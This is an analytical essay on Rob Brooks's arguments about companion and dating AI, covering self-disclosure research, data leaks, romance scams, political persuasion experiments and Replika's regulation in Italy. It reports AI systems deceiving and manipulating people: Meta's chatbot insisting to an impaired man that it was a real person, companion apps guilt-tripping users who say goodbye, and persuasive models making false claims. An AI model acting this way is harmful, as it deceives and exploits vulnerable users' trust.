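# Rob Brooks on commercial incentives, data and manipulation in relationship AI

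## Who Rob Brooks is and how he thinks machines build intimacy

Rob Brooks is an evolutionary biologist who writes about the technologies that people befriend, date through and fall in love with. He is Scientia Professor of Evolution at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, where he founded the Evolution and Ecology Research Centre. According to the Sydney Writers' Festival's page *Robert Brooks*, he studies the trouble that sex and reproduction cause animals, including humans. He set out his view of relationship technology in his book *Artificial Intimacy* (2021). Since then he has followed the subject in a newsletter, *Natural History of the Future*, whose "Artificial Intimacy News" series had reached its tenth issue by August 2025.

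Brooks argues that companion and dating technologies act on people's evolved habits of making friends and falling in love, and that the companies running them can turn the resulting attachment and private data into money and influence. He objects to the business models and to who owns the data, not to the technology itself. In 2021 he wrote that many people cannot get or afford the company and care of others, and that for them an artificial substitute "could prove far better than nothing". His commercial argument rests on a psychological one about how people come to feel close to machines.

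### Three kinds of artificial intimacy

"Artificial intimacy" is Brooks's label for technologies that engage the human capacities for friendship, intimacy, love and sex. Brooks (2021), in *Sex bots, virtual friends, VR lovers*, an article for The Conversation that came out alongside the book, divides them into three types:

- Digital lovers provide sexual stimulation. Sex robots and virtual-reality pornography are examples.
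- Algorithmic matchmakers pair people with dates, friends or content. Tinder does this with dates, and Facebook does it with friends and their news.
- Virtual friends converse with a user as a friend, assistant, therapist or partner would. Brooks's examples run from girlfriend chatbots and therapy apps to Amazon's Alexa.

Brooks thinks sex robots, which get most of the attention, are mostly a distraction. In 2021 he thought voice assistants were by far the most common virtual friends. Companion apps such as Replika, which mainly offer an ongoing relationship with a chatbot, matter most for his later argument.

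He did not expect the types to stay separate. He thought social media platforms might turn from matchmakers into virtual friends that "type, post and speak to us", and that virtual friends and digital lovers might gradually merge. He wrote this about a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT.

### How closeness builds up, and what it leaves behind

Brooks starts with monkeys and apes, which build alliances by spending long hours grooming each other. Humans build them mostly by gossiping, and both methods take time and attention. A machine that talks can build bonds this way too, because until very recently anything that spoke was a person. "Anything we can talk to, we treat it like a human," he told Becher (2026), in *Love in the Age of AI*. On his account, people have no evolved habit of doubting whether a speaker is real, so conversational software gets what he calls a "free pass"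 into human social psychology.

In Brooks's account, a relationship starts with attention and deepens through disclosure. He draws on the psychologists Arthur and Elaine Aron, who see intimacy as including another person in one's sense of self. The Arons randomly paired people and gave each pair 36 questions to take turns asking and answering. The early questions are harmless, such as whom you would most like as a dinner guest. The later ones are very private, such as what you would most regret not having told someone if you died this evening, and why you haven't told them. Other pairs only made small talk. Brooks reports that the pairs who disclosed more grew much closer and stayed closer for many weeks. One couple later married and invited the Arons to the wedding. In this process, called escalating self-disclosure, two parties come to feel close by taking turns revealing steadily more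 private things.

Brooks then applies this to machines. People tell computers all sorts of things, and he cites research in which the more they told, the more they trusted the information they got back. They also liked and trusted a computer more when its programmers had it admit to a weakness, such as running slowly because some of its scripts needed debugging. Brooks predicted that a machine-learning system could search online conversations for the questions that work best, so a virtual friend would not need the Arons' list, though he named no product that did this in 2021.

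When two strangers go through the 36 questions, what they learn about each other stays in their heads. When one of the two is a company's software, the answers can end up on a server. The act that creates the bond also creates a record of the user's feelings, relationships, sexuality and weaknesses (intimate data, for short), which the company may later use to sell things or to persuade. Much of the rest of Brooks's argument depends on this record. Software that is better at drawing people out collects intimate data faster, and having more of it makes it easier to pick the next question. The exchange is also lopsided, because a chatbot risks nothing by confessing to a fault, whereas each of the Arons' strangers risked something by answering.

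LSE's review of the book (2021) objected that Brooks's view of people as human animals "sits uneasily" with a broader view of human progress. That may be a fair complaint about the book, but it weakens the argument here only a little, because the claims about disclosure come from experiments in social psychology and don't depend on the evolutionary story about grooming. That story adds a reason to expect that people will respond to a talking machine even when they know what it is, and experimenters can test this directly.

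### Limited time

Brooks's second premise is that close relationships compete for limited time and mental capacity. His 2024 slides, also titled *Artificial Intimacy*, show a person's social world as a set of circles. The centre has about 1.5 places for a romantic partner or best friend, followed by 5 for people who give emotional support, 15 for a wider "sympathy group", 50 for close friends, 150 for friends and 500 for acquaintances. In this model, a chatbot that moves towards the centre competes for one of very few places.

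In the 2021 article, Brooks wrote that before smartphones, humans spent about 192 minutes a day gossiping and "grooming" one another. By 2021, he wrote, the average social media user spent 153 minutes a day on social media. The second figure can't simply be subtracted from the first, because Brooks says that some of the 153 minutes came out of play and especially sleep. Some of them also went on news of close friends, which is what the platforms try hardest to supply. Both figures predate the spread of chatbots. They show that a lot of time is at stake, but they don't measure how much human contact a virtual friend displaces.

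In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group. The difference was small (a standardised effect of −0.10), but it was still there two weeks after the fourteen-day group had gone back to using AI. That group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. This is good support for Brooks's premise because random assignment lets the researchers draw conclusions about cause.

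It supports the premise in a way he may not have expected, though. An assistant can apparently reduce human contact even when its users don't grow fond of it. About 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, and their comments suggest that without it, they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI.

### Does disclosure to a machine produce closeness?

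Brooks's group has tested the central step. The 2024 slides include a diagram from an experiment by Megan Eng, Sylvia Harmon-Jones and Brooks that compared deep with minimal self-disclosure in chatbots. The diagram connects depth of disclosure, information given, information received and a score on the "Inclusion of Other in the Self" scale, on which people pick the pair of overlapping circles that best depicts their closeness to someone. Several paths are positive, and the direct effect is labelled as not significant. The natural reading is that depth brings people closer through the information they exchange and does little without it, but this interpretation rests on one diagram. The slides give no sample size or procedure. The work was listed as "in prep" and does not seem to have been published since, so it is weak evidence.

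Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) report much firmer results in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They ran two double-blind randomised studies with 492 students in Germany, using a fifteen-minute text version of the Arons' exercise. Participants answered eight questions, either small talk or deep talk, and after each one read a partner's answer to the same question. The researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance, half from people in a laboratory and half from PaLM 2, an older Google language model, which wrote as six invented students. Participants then rated their closeness to the partner on a nine-step version of the circles scale.

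In the first study, everyone believed their partner was human. After deep talk, people felt closer to the AI (4.48 on average) than to real humans (3.85). After small talk, they felt closer to the humans (4.33 versus 3.82), but that gap could easily be due to chance.

| What participants believed | Result for closeness |
|---|---|
| Partner is human, deep talk | AI-written answers 4.48, human-written answers 3.85 |
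| Partner is human, small talk | AI-written answers 3.82, human-written answers 4.33 (not significant) |
| Partner is an AI, deep talk, both kinds of answer | 3.72, against 4.17 for those who believed the partner was human |

In the second study, which looked only at deep talk, the researchers told a new set of participants that their partner was an AI. This resembles using a companion app, whose users generally know what they are talking to. The belief lowered closeness, but ratings still rose by about one step over the fifteen minutes. People who thought they were writing to an AI wrote answers about 8% shorter, but the same share of their words concerned themselves, their feelings and their relationships. Another experiment, which PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes, found that people disclosed more when the chatbot was introduced as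 human, though its researchers said the effects were not dramatic. Telling people that their partner is an AI therefore seems to weaken the process somewhat without stopping it.

So far this is good for Brooks. Two details are less comfortable.

Overall, deep talk produced no more closeness than small talk (4.17 against 4.06), even though the Arons' exercise is famous for that contrast. This may be because every answer was written beforehand, so participants weren't responding to each other.

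The AI's answers contained more self-disclosure than the humans' did, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. How much participants disclosed had no reliable link to how close they felt, though they disclosed slightly more when the partner's answers came from the AI. The likely sequence is that the AI discloses something, the person feels closer to it, and the person then discloses something in return. Brooks's claim that bond and data arise together still holds for the exchange as a whole, but in this experiment closeness was linked to what the partner disclosed, not to what participants disclosed themselves.

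Experiments with live chatbots fill part of the gap. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports two by Alessia Telari and colleagues in Italy. In the first, 163 people chatted freely for eight minutes with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be warm, instructed to be factual, or left on its default setting. The warm version scored highest on almost every measure, including closeness. In the second, with 158 people, the chatbot asked either small-talk questions or deep ones adapted from the closeness exercise, again in a warm or a factual style. Deep questions led people to reveal more, which gave the chatbot more chances to be supportive, and people felt close because they felt understood. Depth had no direct effect on closeness, which the Eng diagram also appears to show.

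In 2021 Brooks imagined machines searching for the best questions, but Telari's results suggest that the replies matter more. If anything, that is more convenient for a company, which can make the replies warm with a few background instructions. This evidence is also short-term, since both of Telari's experiments used a single session, with mostly young adults. Kleinert and colleagues excluded people with mental health difficulties, who may well be the most affected.

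Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues at Stanford studied real use over months by surveying 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people design chatbot characters and talk to them. The study appeared in Nature Human Behaviour, and Stanford publicised it in August with the article *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026). The team analysed chat histories from 237 of the participants (Stanford's article says 244 donated them) and measured well-being with six questions about things such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging.

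Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but slightly over half described their chatbot in words like "friend" or "romantic partner". People who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, whether the researchers identified them by their stated reason, their description or their chat histories. Greater willingness to disclose went with lower well-being among people who gave companionship as their main reason, and with very slightly higher well-being among everyone else. The disclosure finding is less certain than the companionship one, because it was not significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions.

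The researchers surveyed people only once, so they cannot tell whether confiding in a chatbot makes people feel worse or whether people who feel worse confide in chatbots, as they acknowledge in the paper. Stanford's article is less careful, stating that users with few offline ties "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots", which would take a before-and-after comparison to establish. Brooks's argument about data does not depend on which explanation is right, because a company that keeps its users' conversations has a record of what they confided either way. In the donated chats, the most revealing conversations were largely about emotional distress, and most of the rest were about suicidal thoughts and substance use.

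## The 2021 warning about intimate data and manipulation

Brooks described what could go wrong in April 2021, in the statement with which his university publicised the book, UNSW's *Virtual sex and dollbots could lead to exploitation, academic warns*. His premise is that people do not own the data they give to these technologies, so whoever holds the data can exploit them. The book's description on New Books Network, a podcast site, likewise presents the machines as "fueled by masses of user data". He named four harms:

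- Blackmail. People want to keep a simulated relationship private, so anyone who gets hold of the record can threaten to reveal it.
- A companion that works for a scammer. It wins the user's trust and then hands the data to a human, who commits the fraud.
- A companion that is itself the scammer. Brooks thought machines might turn out to be the best scammers of all.
- Matching systems that serve whoever pays. A system that can find people a partner can also steer them towards what "paying advertisers and political candidates want".

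Brooks offered these as possibilities and gave no cases. Evidence relevant to all four now exists, though much of it comes from outside companion apps.

"Ownership" is a slightly misleading word for the problem, because most of these harms depend on someone other than the user being able to read the record and act on it. A user could legally own every message and still be harmed if the company stored the messages carelessly. Users often have little say in who has access. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026), a law article by a retired Texas judge, reports that Mozilla examined eleven companion chatbots in 2024 and that more than half would not let users delete their data.

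A lone developer may also read users' conversations. One developer, Campo, launched a companion site called Seewa AI on his own in March. It had nearly 400 users and about $100 a month in revenue when he spoke to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026). He reads users' conversations, and on a video call he showed the reporters how he could watch user activity from his laptop.

### Leaks and blackmail

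In 2025 researchers at Cybernews found that two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left users' conversations open to the internet. Reading them took no skilled hacking, according to Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025), because the apps' Hong Kong maker had put no access controls on a server that passes messages between parts of the system. The server stayed open from the end of August to mid-September, according to heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone*.

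Browning reports that the leak covered more than 400,000 users and included over 43 million messages they had sent to their companions (about 107 each) and more than 600,000 images and videos. Leaked purchase records showed that some users had spent as much as $18,000. The leak did not directly include names or email addresses, which makes blackmail harder, but someone could match the leaked IP addresses and device identifiers with records from earlier breaches.

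The breach of MyLovely.AI in April 2026 affected fewer people but was probably more dangerous for them, because it exposed both their secrets and a way for blackmailers to contact them. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026) reports that a database covering 106,362 registered users appeared on a dark-web forum, with their email addresses, explicit images and the exact prompts they had written. Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed* gives a higher total of 113,000 exposed explicit prompts.

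In an earlier case, the companion site Muah.ai revealed in October 2024 that a hacker had stolen a database of users' interactions with its chatbots. Browning reports that some prompts described child sexual abuse, and that the data tied them to email addresses, many of which seemed to be personal accounts with real names.

Of the harms Brooks describes, the first therefore has the best evidence from companion apps themselves, at least for exposure. Browning discusses extortion as a possible result of such leaks. The leaks also differ from what "exploitation" suggests, because the companies failed to guard the secrets rather than setting out to use them against anyone.

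### Scams

The best evidence on scams comes from Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They studied romance-baiting, in which criminals build a relationship by text over weeks or months and then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five scam victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking.

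In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% did nothing but make contact and build trust. Workers had to find out a target's name, age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. Once the target trusted them, they passed the person to senior staff, who took the money. This is very close to the handover Brooks described, except that coerced people act as the companion.

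AI has a supporting role. From late 2024 the researchers asked 34 insiders about it, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies to messages they pasted in from victims. The researchers heard no reports of software running the whole trust-building stage. The main reason is that trafficked workers still cost less than the AI would. The researchers expect this to change as AI gets cheaper, but they expect humans to keep the last step, where the money changes hands, because the syndicates consider it too important to delegate. If they are right, this crime will look more like Brooks's companion that works for a scammer than like his machine that does everything itself.

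Gressel and colleagues tested whether a machine could build trust by having 22 people each text two partners over WhatsApp for seven days. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent built from commercial models and disguised with typing delays and small typos. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. 46% complied with the AI's request, compared with 18% for the human partners. Participants also reported trusting the AI more.

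In a sample of 22, those percentages represent about ten people and four people. The partners recommended different apps, one for puzzles and one for productivity, and used different pretexts, which may explain some of the gap. The human partners were university recruits with six hours' training, and were presumably less skilled than professional scammers. The size of the AI's advantage is therefore very uncertain. The experiment better supports the more basic claim that an AI can maintain a trusting relationship for a week with people who mostly take it for a human.

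None of this happened in a companion app, where users know they are talking to software. The nearest case in Browning's article involves Meta's chatbot "Big sis Billie". In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef with cognitive problems after a stroke, set out to meet the "young woman" he had been chatting with, after the chatbot had repeatedly told him it was real and given him an address. He fell on the way and died three days later. Meta's own chatbot had deceived him about whether it was a person, but this was not a fraud for money.

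In the theoretical article *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue more broadly that companion products can turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design, so that the company exploits its own users in the ordinary course of business. Calling this a scam stretches the word. The $18,000 in the Chattee records shows how much a user may spend on a companion, but not that anyone tricked the user into spending it.

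### Dating apps and who they serve

In the UNSW statement, Brooks said dating apps were bad at making good matches but very good at pairing people of similar attractiveness and starting a conversation, which is where closeness begins on his account of intimacy. He also thought Tinder divided attention more unequally than perhaps any mating market in history, with attractive men doing very well and unattractive men getting almost no attention, though he gave no figures for this.

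A dating company has a conflict of interest, since couples who stay together stop needing its app. Brooks doesn't raise this in the statement, but others do. Michigan Public (2024) calls it the "dating app paradox". Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, denies that the paradox exists and told the broadcaster that great user experiences drive its business. *What makes us keep swiping* (University of Technology Sydney, 2024) reports that a class action in the United States accused the company of a "predatory" business model and of using features meant to get people addicted. Lajante, a researcher interviewed by Toronto Metropolitan University (2026), says that apps keep people engaged with unpredictable rewards and then push premium features.

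This evidence, which consists of an accusation, a denial and an expert's view of the design, makes the incentive plausible but doesn't show that any company deliberately makes worse matches. It also concerns a company acting in its own interest, whereas Brooks worried about companies acting for outsiders who pay them.

### Changing political minds

The outsiders Brooks warned about were advertisers and political candidates. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use chatbot conversations to choose which ads people see. Researchers have tested political persuasion by chatbots in large experiments.

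In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points relative to the control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, and over a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

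These large effects support Brooks's view that talking machines can persuade, but they give much less support to his argument about data. The researchers also personalised the conversations by giving models the participant's own opinion and reasons and, in some versions, nine facts such as age, gender and party. This added less than half a point on average and never more than one. Models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with factual claims, many of which were wrong. When the researchers told the strongest version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under other instructions. These bots changed people's minds by arguing with them, whereas Brooks had imagined bots "telling everybody what they want to hear".

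Brooks could reasonably reply that nine facts about a stranger are much less than months of confessions, and that nobody in these experiments thought of the model as a friend. The result is evidence against the idea that knowing a few things about people makes them much easier to persuade, but it leaves open whether attachment to the model does.

Chatbots also persuaded people in experiments on candidates, but the effects were smaller. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in about six minutes.

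What people do matters more to a campaign than their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The approaches that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The choice of technique made little difference, and the researchers, who had to pay participants to talk to the models, suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage.

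A companion app doesn't have that obstacle, because its users come back by choice. This seems a better reason to worry about political influence through companions than the personalisation results. But it is an inference from experiments with general-purpose models, in which researchers openly ran the conversations. The experiments don't show that a companion app has influenced its users' politics.

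### What Brooks wanted done

In the UNSW statement, Brooks said that social media companies should not get monopoly control over data. He wanted governments to regulate the technologies to keep people safe and ensure consent where it is needed, but he did not want a crackdown on the technologies' sexual side. He was worried about activists who opposed sex robots, digital lovers and sex work together, and about new laws that made providers responsible for sexual content online.

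Limiting monopolies makes most sense against political and commercial influence, where the number of people a company reaches matters. It would do little to prevent blackmail, because the exposed conversations came from specialist companion services rather than social media giants, and one man runs Seewa AI from a laptop. Spreading the same secrets across more companies could also give thieves more targets.

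Regulation is better suited to preventing leaks, although Brooks named no particular rules. A security requirement would be an obvious start, since only one of the eleven chatbots Mozilla studied met its minimum security standards.

Brooks's plea for sexual tolerance also bears on data, although he didn't make the connection. Blackmail depends on shame, so a stolen chat log would be worth less to a criminal if people cared less that a neighbour had a virtual girlfriend. Tolerance wouldn't remove the threat for all content, as the Muah.ai prompts about children show.

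In *What virtual reality and artificial intelligence will mean for sex*, published in the Los Angeles Times in November 2021, Brooks argues for tolerance of artificial intimacy. He describes installing Replika and creating a companion called Hope, with green hair and violet eyes. He writes that she asked how he was feeling, listened to the answer and seemed intent on flirting with him. He expected sex robots to remain a niche product and virtual reality to spread further, and he predicted a culture war in which the religious right and the anti-porn left would attack both. "On balance, though, I side with the machines and against the puritans," he wrote. He thought artificial intimacy could make sexuality more relaxed, inclusive and humane if societies were mature enough to give it a chance.

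Brooks writes that he can share his thoughts, feelings, beliefs and wishes with Hope but doesn't mention who else might read them, an odd omission seven months after the UNSW warning. The two positions are compatible, but the essay treats censors as the main threat to artificial intimacy, and a reader of the essay alone would not guess that he had reservations about the business.

### Did he misunderstand intimacy?

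Two reviewers objected to the book's basic view of intimacy. Natalia Kucirkova, in *Book Review*, the LSE piece quoted earlier, argues that Brooks's comparisons with animals risk reducing intimacy to physical pleasure and that he neglects trust, empathy and belonging. A reviewer in The Border Mail, an Australian newspaper, complains that he treats intimacy as a "quasi-economic problem", with sex as a scarce good that technology could distribute more fairly.

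The charge is fair for part of what Brooks says. In the UNSW statement he describes a "huge, unmet demand for sex" and hopes that better sex robots will make people's search for it less frantic and violent. He does treat sex as a matter of supply there, and he offers no evidence that the robots would have this effect. If lonely people mainly want someone to understand them, a better robot may not help much. The charge is less fair to his account of friendship, because Kucirkova herself quotes a passage in which he says that friendship and love grow out of attention, generosity and self-disclosure.

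Neither reviewer weakens the argument about data much. Kucirkova accepts it and goes further than Brooks's statement, writing that personal data is what lets robots persuade people to invest emotionally. The Border Mail's reviewer agrees that Facebook and Instagram have grown rich by manipulating the desire for connection, but doubts that they change how people feel about each other, and regards online scams as an old fraud in a new medium. The interviews with scam workers support the last point so far, since AI has made an existing fraud more efficient and has not replaced it.

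The same reviewer concludes that a convincing simulation is "not really intimacy at all". That may be true, but people confide in a chatbot because of how the exchange feels to them, and the company gets the record either way. If anything, the critics' own view implies a worse data problem, because someone who wants understanding has to explain their life, which reveals more than the few sexual preferences disclosed by someone who wants only stimulation.

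Kucirkova's other objection was that Brooks underestimated how long people would take to let these technologies into their intimate lives. She may still be right about sex robots, which Brooks himself expected to stay niche, but people adopted chatbots quickly. Browning puts Replika at more than 40 million users and Character.AI at more than 25 million. Of the 337 companion apps making money worldwide by mid-2025, 128 had launched that year.

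## Replika and the case for charging users, 2021 to 2025

Brooks's view of how companion companies should earn their money comes largely from one app, Replika, and from Hope, the flirtatious companion he created on it in 2021. When he asked about romance, he found it would cost about US$70 a year. He described this in a February 2023 article for The Conversation, which ThePrint reprinted as *I tried the Replika AI companion*. *My Friend the Chatbot*, his November 2024 essay in Quillette, gives the price as $69.99 a year for a "Pro" version with a deeper emotional connection and sexual conversation.

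Others had much the same experience. A writer for UnHerd (2023) reports that her Replika, Kai, offered her selfies "for a price" within five minutes of saying hello, and kept making advances after she turned them down. Replika is also fairly cheap. Brooks's quoted price works out at less than $6 a month, while companion apps that charge tend to cost $10 to $20, according to Scientific American, which mentions Replika's "partner" and "spouse" settings among the paid features.

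None of these accounts shows that the company designed the flirting as a sales pitch, although the free version creates a wish that only the paid version satisfies. The company has given another reason for the paywall. In 2023 it told Italian regulators that charging for adult content kept it away from children, because a payment card serves as an extra check on age.

### Why Brooks preferred subscriptions

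Despite the upgrade request, Brooks concluded in the February 2023 article that subscription was the best business model available. A company that doesn't charge its users has to earn money from someone else, usually advertisers, and its users become what it sells. He thought people who paid would expect privacy.

This is a plausible claim about which model is least bad. A company with subscribers has less need to sell their data, which should reduce some of the dangers from intimate data that he had listed in 2021. The weak point is the word "expect", because customers' expectations only constrain a company if customers can find out what it does with their data and are willing to leave when they don't like it. Few users can inspect a company's servers, and people who have grown fond of a companion may not want to leave.

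Replika also doesn't fit neatly into Brooks's distinction, because it has both free and paid versions. He used the free version, so by his own rule he was the product.

### The changes of February 2023

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company that runs Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. (Brooks gives the date as 3 February, when the authority announced the order.) In the order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the authority objected that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. Even when users said they were under age, the app did not block them, and the chatbot kept giving them unsuitable replies. The authority also thought that an app meant to act on people's moods could increase the risks to emotionally vulnerable people. It did not specify the size of any fine,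 but the European regulation it relied on allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

That month Luka also switched off erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Brooks wrote that users saw their companions "turn cold as ice overnight". Mozilla's privacy review of the app, *Replika* (2024), mentions earlier complaints that companions had been coming on too strong and even turning abusive, and says the change left some subscribers heartbroken. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research in which users reported grief-like reactions.

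Brooks compared these users with the victims of romance scams, who can grieve for a partner who never existed. The grief is comparable, but scam victims learn that they were deceived, whereas Replika's users knew they were talking to software and lost their companions because the company changed the product.

He also asked whether a company that has sold someone a relationship may suddenly withdraw it. Luka partly reversed its decision, restoring sexual conversation for people who had been active users on 1 February 2023 but not for anyone who joined later. Mozilla describes this as a response to the upset, which somewhat supports Brooks's model, since a company that depends on renewals has reason to listen when its customers are miserable. But Luka restored the feature by choice. A yearly subscription buys access to a service and does not obviously oblige the company to keep a companion's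 character the same.

Regulators can also end these relationships. The authority ordered an immediate halt in Italy, so Luka blocked the whole app there and Italian users lost their companions. The authority cited emotional vulnerability as a reason to act, but made no provision for vulnerable people who already relied on the app. It had not asked Luka to remove erotic roleplay, in Italy or elsewhere, although Luka later listed that restriction among its responses to the order.

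The case then went on for more than two years. On 22 June 2023 the authority agreed to suspend the order on six conditions, including an updated privacy policy, an age gate on every registration page and a simple way for users to request deletion of their data. Luka planned a free version for Italy and a paid one with romantic but no sexual content.

The authority found in its final decision, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), that at the time of the first order Luka had not identified a legal basis for its various uses of personal data. Luka had also published its privacy policy only in English, had not told users how long it would keep their data, and had no working age check. In May 2025 the authority announced a €5 million fine in a press release, Garante privacy's *AI* (2025). It added that Replika's current age checks still had several faults, and it opened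 a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its language model. An appeal was pending when the authority published the decision.

At the exchange rate of the time, the fine equalled the price of roughly 80,000 yearly subscriptions. The findings show that a company can charge its users and still fail to tell them properly what it does with their data. Without that information, subscribers have little basis for expecting privacy. The findings don't show that Luka sold anyone's secrets.

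### How much privacy does paying buy?

Luka told the Italian authority in March 2023 that it didn't use Replika conversations for advertising or marketing. Mozilla found the same commitment in February 2024, and Luka repeats it in the Replika *Privacy Policy* in force in November 2026. If Luka keeps this promise, Replika avoids the outcome Brooks feared most from a free service.

Luka does use conversations in other ways. A copy of the policy on the Italian website Civile.it (2023), dated four days after the order, lists training Replika's models among the uses of text messages. In May 2023 Luka gave the authority a narrower description, saying it trained only on users' ratings and short snippets of chat, after removing names and other identifiers and shuffling the snippets. The current policy similarly says that Luka anonymises small portions of messages and uses them to improve the chatbot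 and its safety systems. Mozilla was uneasy about this kind of assurance because researchers have often identified people in supposedly anonymous data.

The information surrounding the conversations has had much weaker protection. Mozilla counted 210 trackers within five minutes of use, with data going to Facebook and the marketing firm AppsFlyer. It found that Luka shared behavioural data with advertisers and possibly sold it. Its reviewers opened an account with the password "11111111" and could not delete messages without deleting the whole account.

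Piispanen, Myllyviita and colleagues (2024), in *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats*, compared Replika's legal documents with press coverage and came to similar conclusions. Users could opt out of some tracking on the website, but the researchers found no way to limit what the app collected. On 28 March one of them asked for a copy of his data, as the policy allowed. He had received nothing by 10 August, although European law normally gives companies one month to respond. This was a single request, and the researchers say they picked a "shady case" and relied on mostly critical coverage. These limitations matter less for the finding about opt-outs, which comes from Luka's own documents.

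Luka has since improved some of this. In 2024, Mozilla could not refuse cookies on the website. Under Replika's *Cookie Policy* as of November 2026, visitors from Europe can reject advertising cookies as easily as accept them, and Luka sends nothing about them to advertising partners without consent. In the United States, Luka shares this data unless the user opts out, and it concedes that the sharing may count as a "sale" of personal information under state laws. The partners, Meta, Google and AppsFlyer, can learn when someone signs up, starts a trial or makes a purchase, and how much that person paid. Luka uses this data to measure its advertising and to find more people like its existing customers.

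This is awkward for Brooks's argument, which implies that paying should take a user out of the market for data. Here the payment is itself data that goes to Meta and Google. Luka's promise about conversations also covers free users, so subscribers get nothing extra on this point. More tellingly, subscribers in Europe have better default protection than those in the United States, although both pay the same company. This suggests that the law has done more for the Europeans' privacy than the subscription has.

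Users may also have trouble working out what they have agreed to. In June 2026 Luka promised in Replika's App Store listing that conversations were "not shared with any third parties". Under the November policy, Luka passes conversation data to outside companies whose AI models generate the replies. It says it removes identifying details first, sends as little as it can, and forbids those companies to train on the data. This is still sharing with third parties, although it is very different from selling chats to advertisers.

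Luka also tells users not to share sensitive information, including details of their health, sex life or sexual orientation. Where the law requires explicit consent, it treats users as having consented if they continue to share such information after seeing this notice. That is an odd condition for a product that sells romance and whose users grow close to it by confiding in it. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), an analysis of romantic AI platforms, argues that companies should redesign consent to account for emotional dependence and for the fact that training a model on someone's data can't be undone. The point about dependence applies here because a user who is attached to a companion can't withhold consent without giving up much of the relationship.

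### What a subscription rewards

Brooks's defence of subscriptions is mainly about data. He says less about emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a companion so strong that losing it causes distress, and on that point the way subscriptions earn money weakens his case. At $70 a year, a user who leaves after one year brings in $70, and a user who stays for five brings in $350. If a share *r* of subscribers renews each year, the average subscriber brings in 70/(1 − *r*) dollars, which is $140 if half renew and $350 if 80% do. The company can therefore multiply its income two and a half times without finding new customers, by making people less inclined to leave.

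These illustrative numbers leave out discounts, price changes and the cost of running the service. People also renew because they like the product, so a high renewal rate doesn't prove dependence, but the company earns the same $350 from a user who can't bear to stop as from a contented one.

Subscriptions still differ from advertising in a way that supports Brooks's argument. Advertisers pay for attention, so a company that sells ads gains from every extra hour. A flat fee brings in the same amount whether the subscriber chats for ten minutes a day or three hours, and longer chats cost more to run. A subscription company therefore has less reason to keep people chatting, so long as they renew.

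### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied what happens when a user tries to leave, a moment when the company's interest and the user's wishes differ. They first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, though the rate passed 50% in some of the longest ones.

They then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o, playing the part of a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times on each app, for 1,200 farewells in all, and two people coded the replies. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained emotional manipulation. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

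Replika carried no ads and its rate was 31%, which is fairly direct evidence that going without ads does not prevent manipulation. The rates for the other apps don't closely follow the business model either. PolyBuzz (59%) and Talkie (57%) carried ads and had the highest rates, but Chai also carried ads and had the lowest of the five (13.5%). Character.AI had no ads and a rate of 26.5%. Five apps are too few to settle which model is worse, and most of them mixed several sources of income. The researchers also used only new accounts or fresh conversations, so they didn't learn how the apps treat long-standing subscribers.

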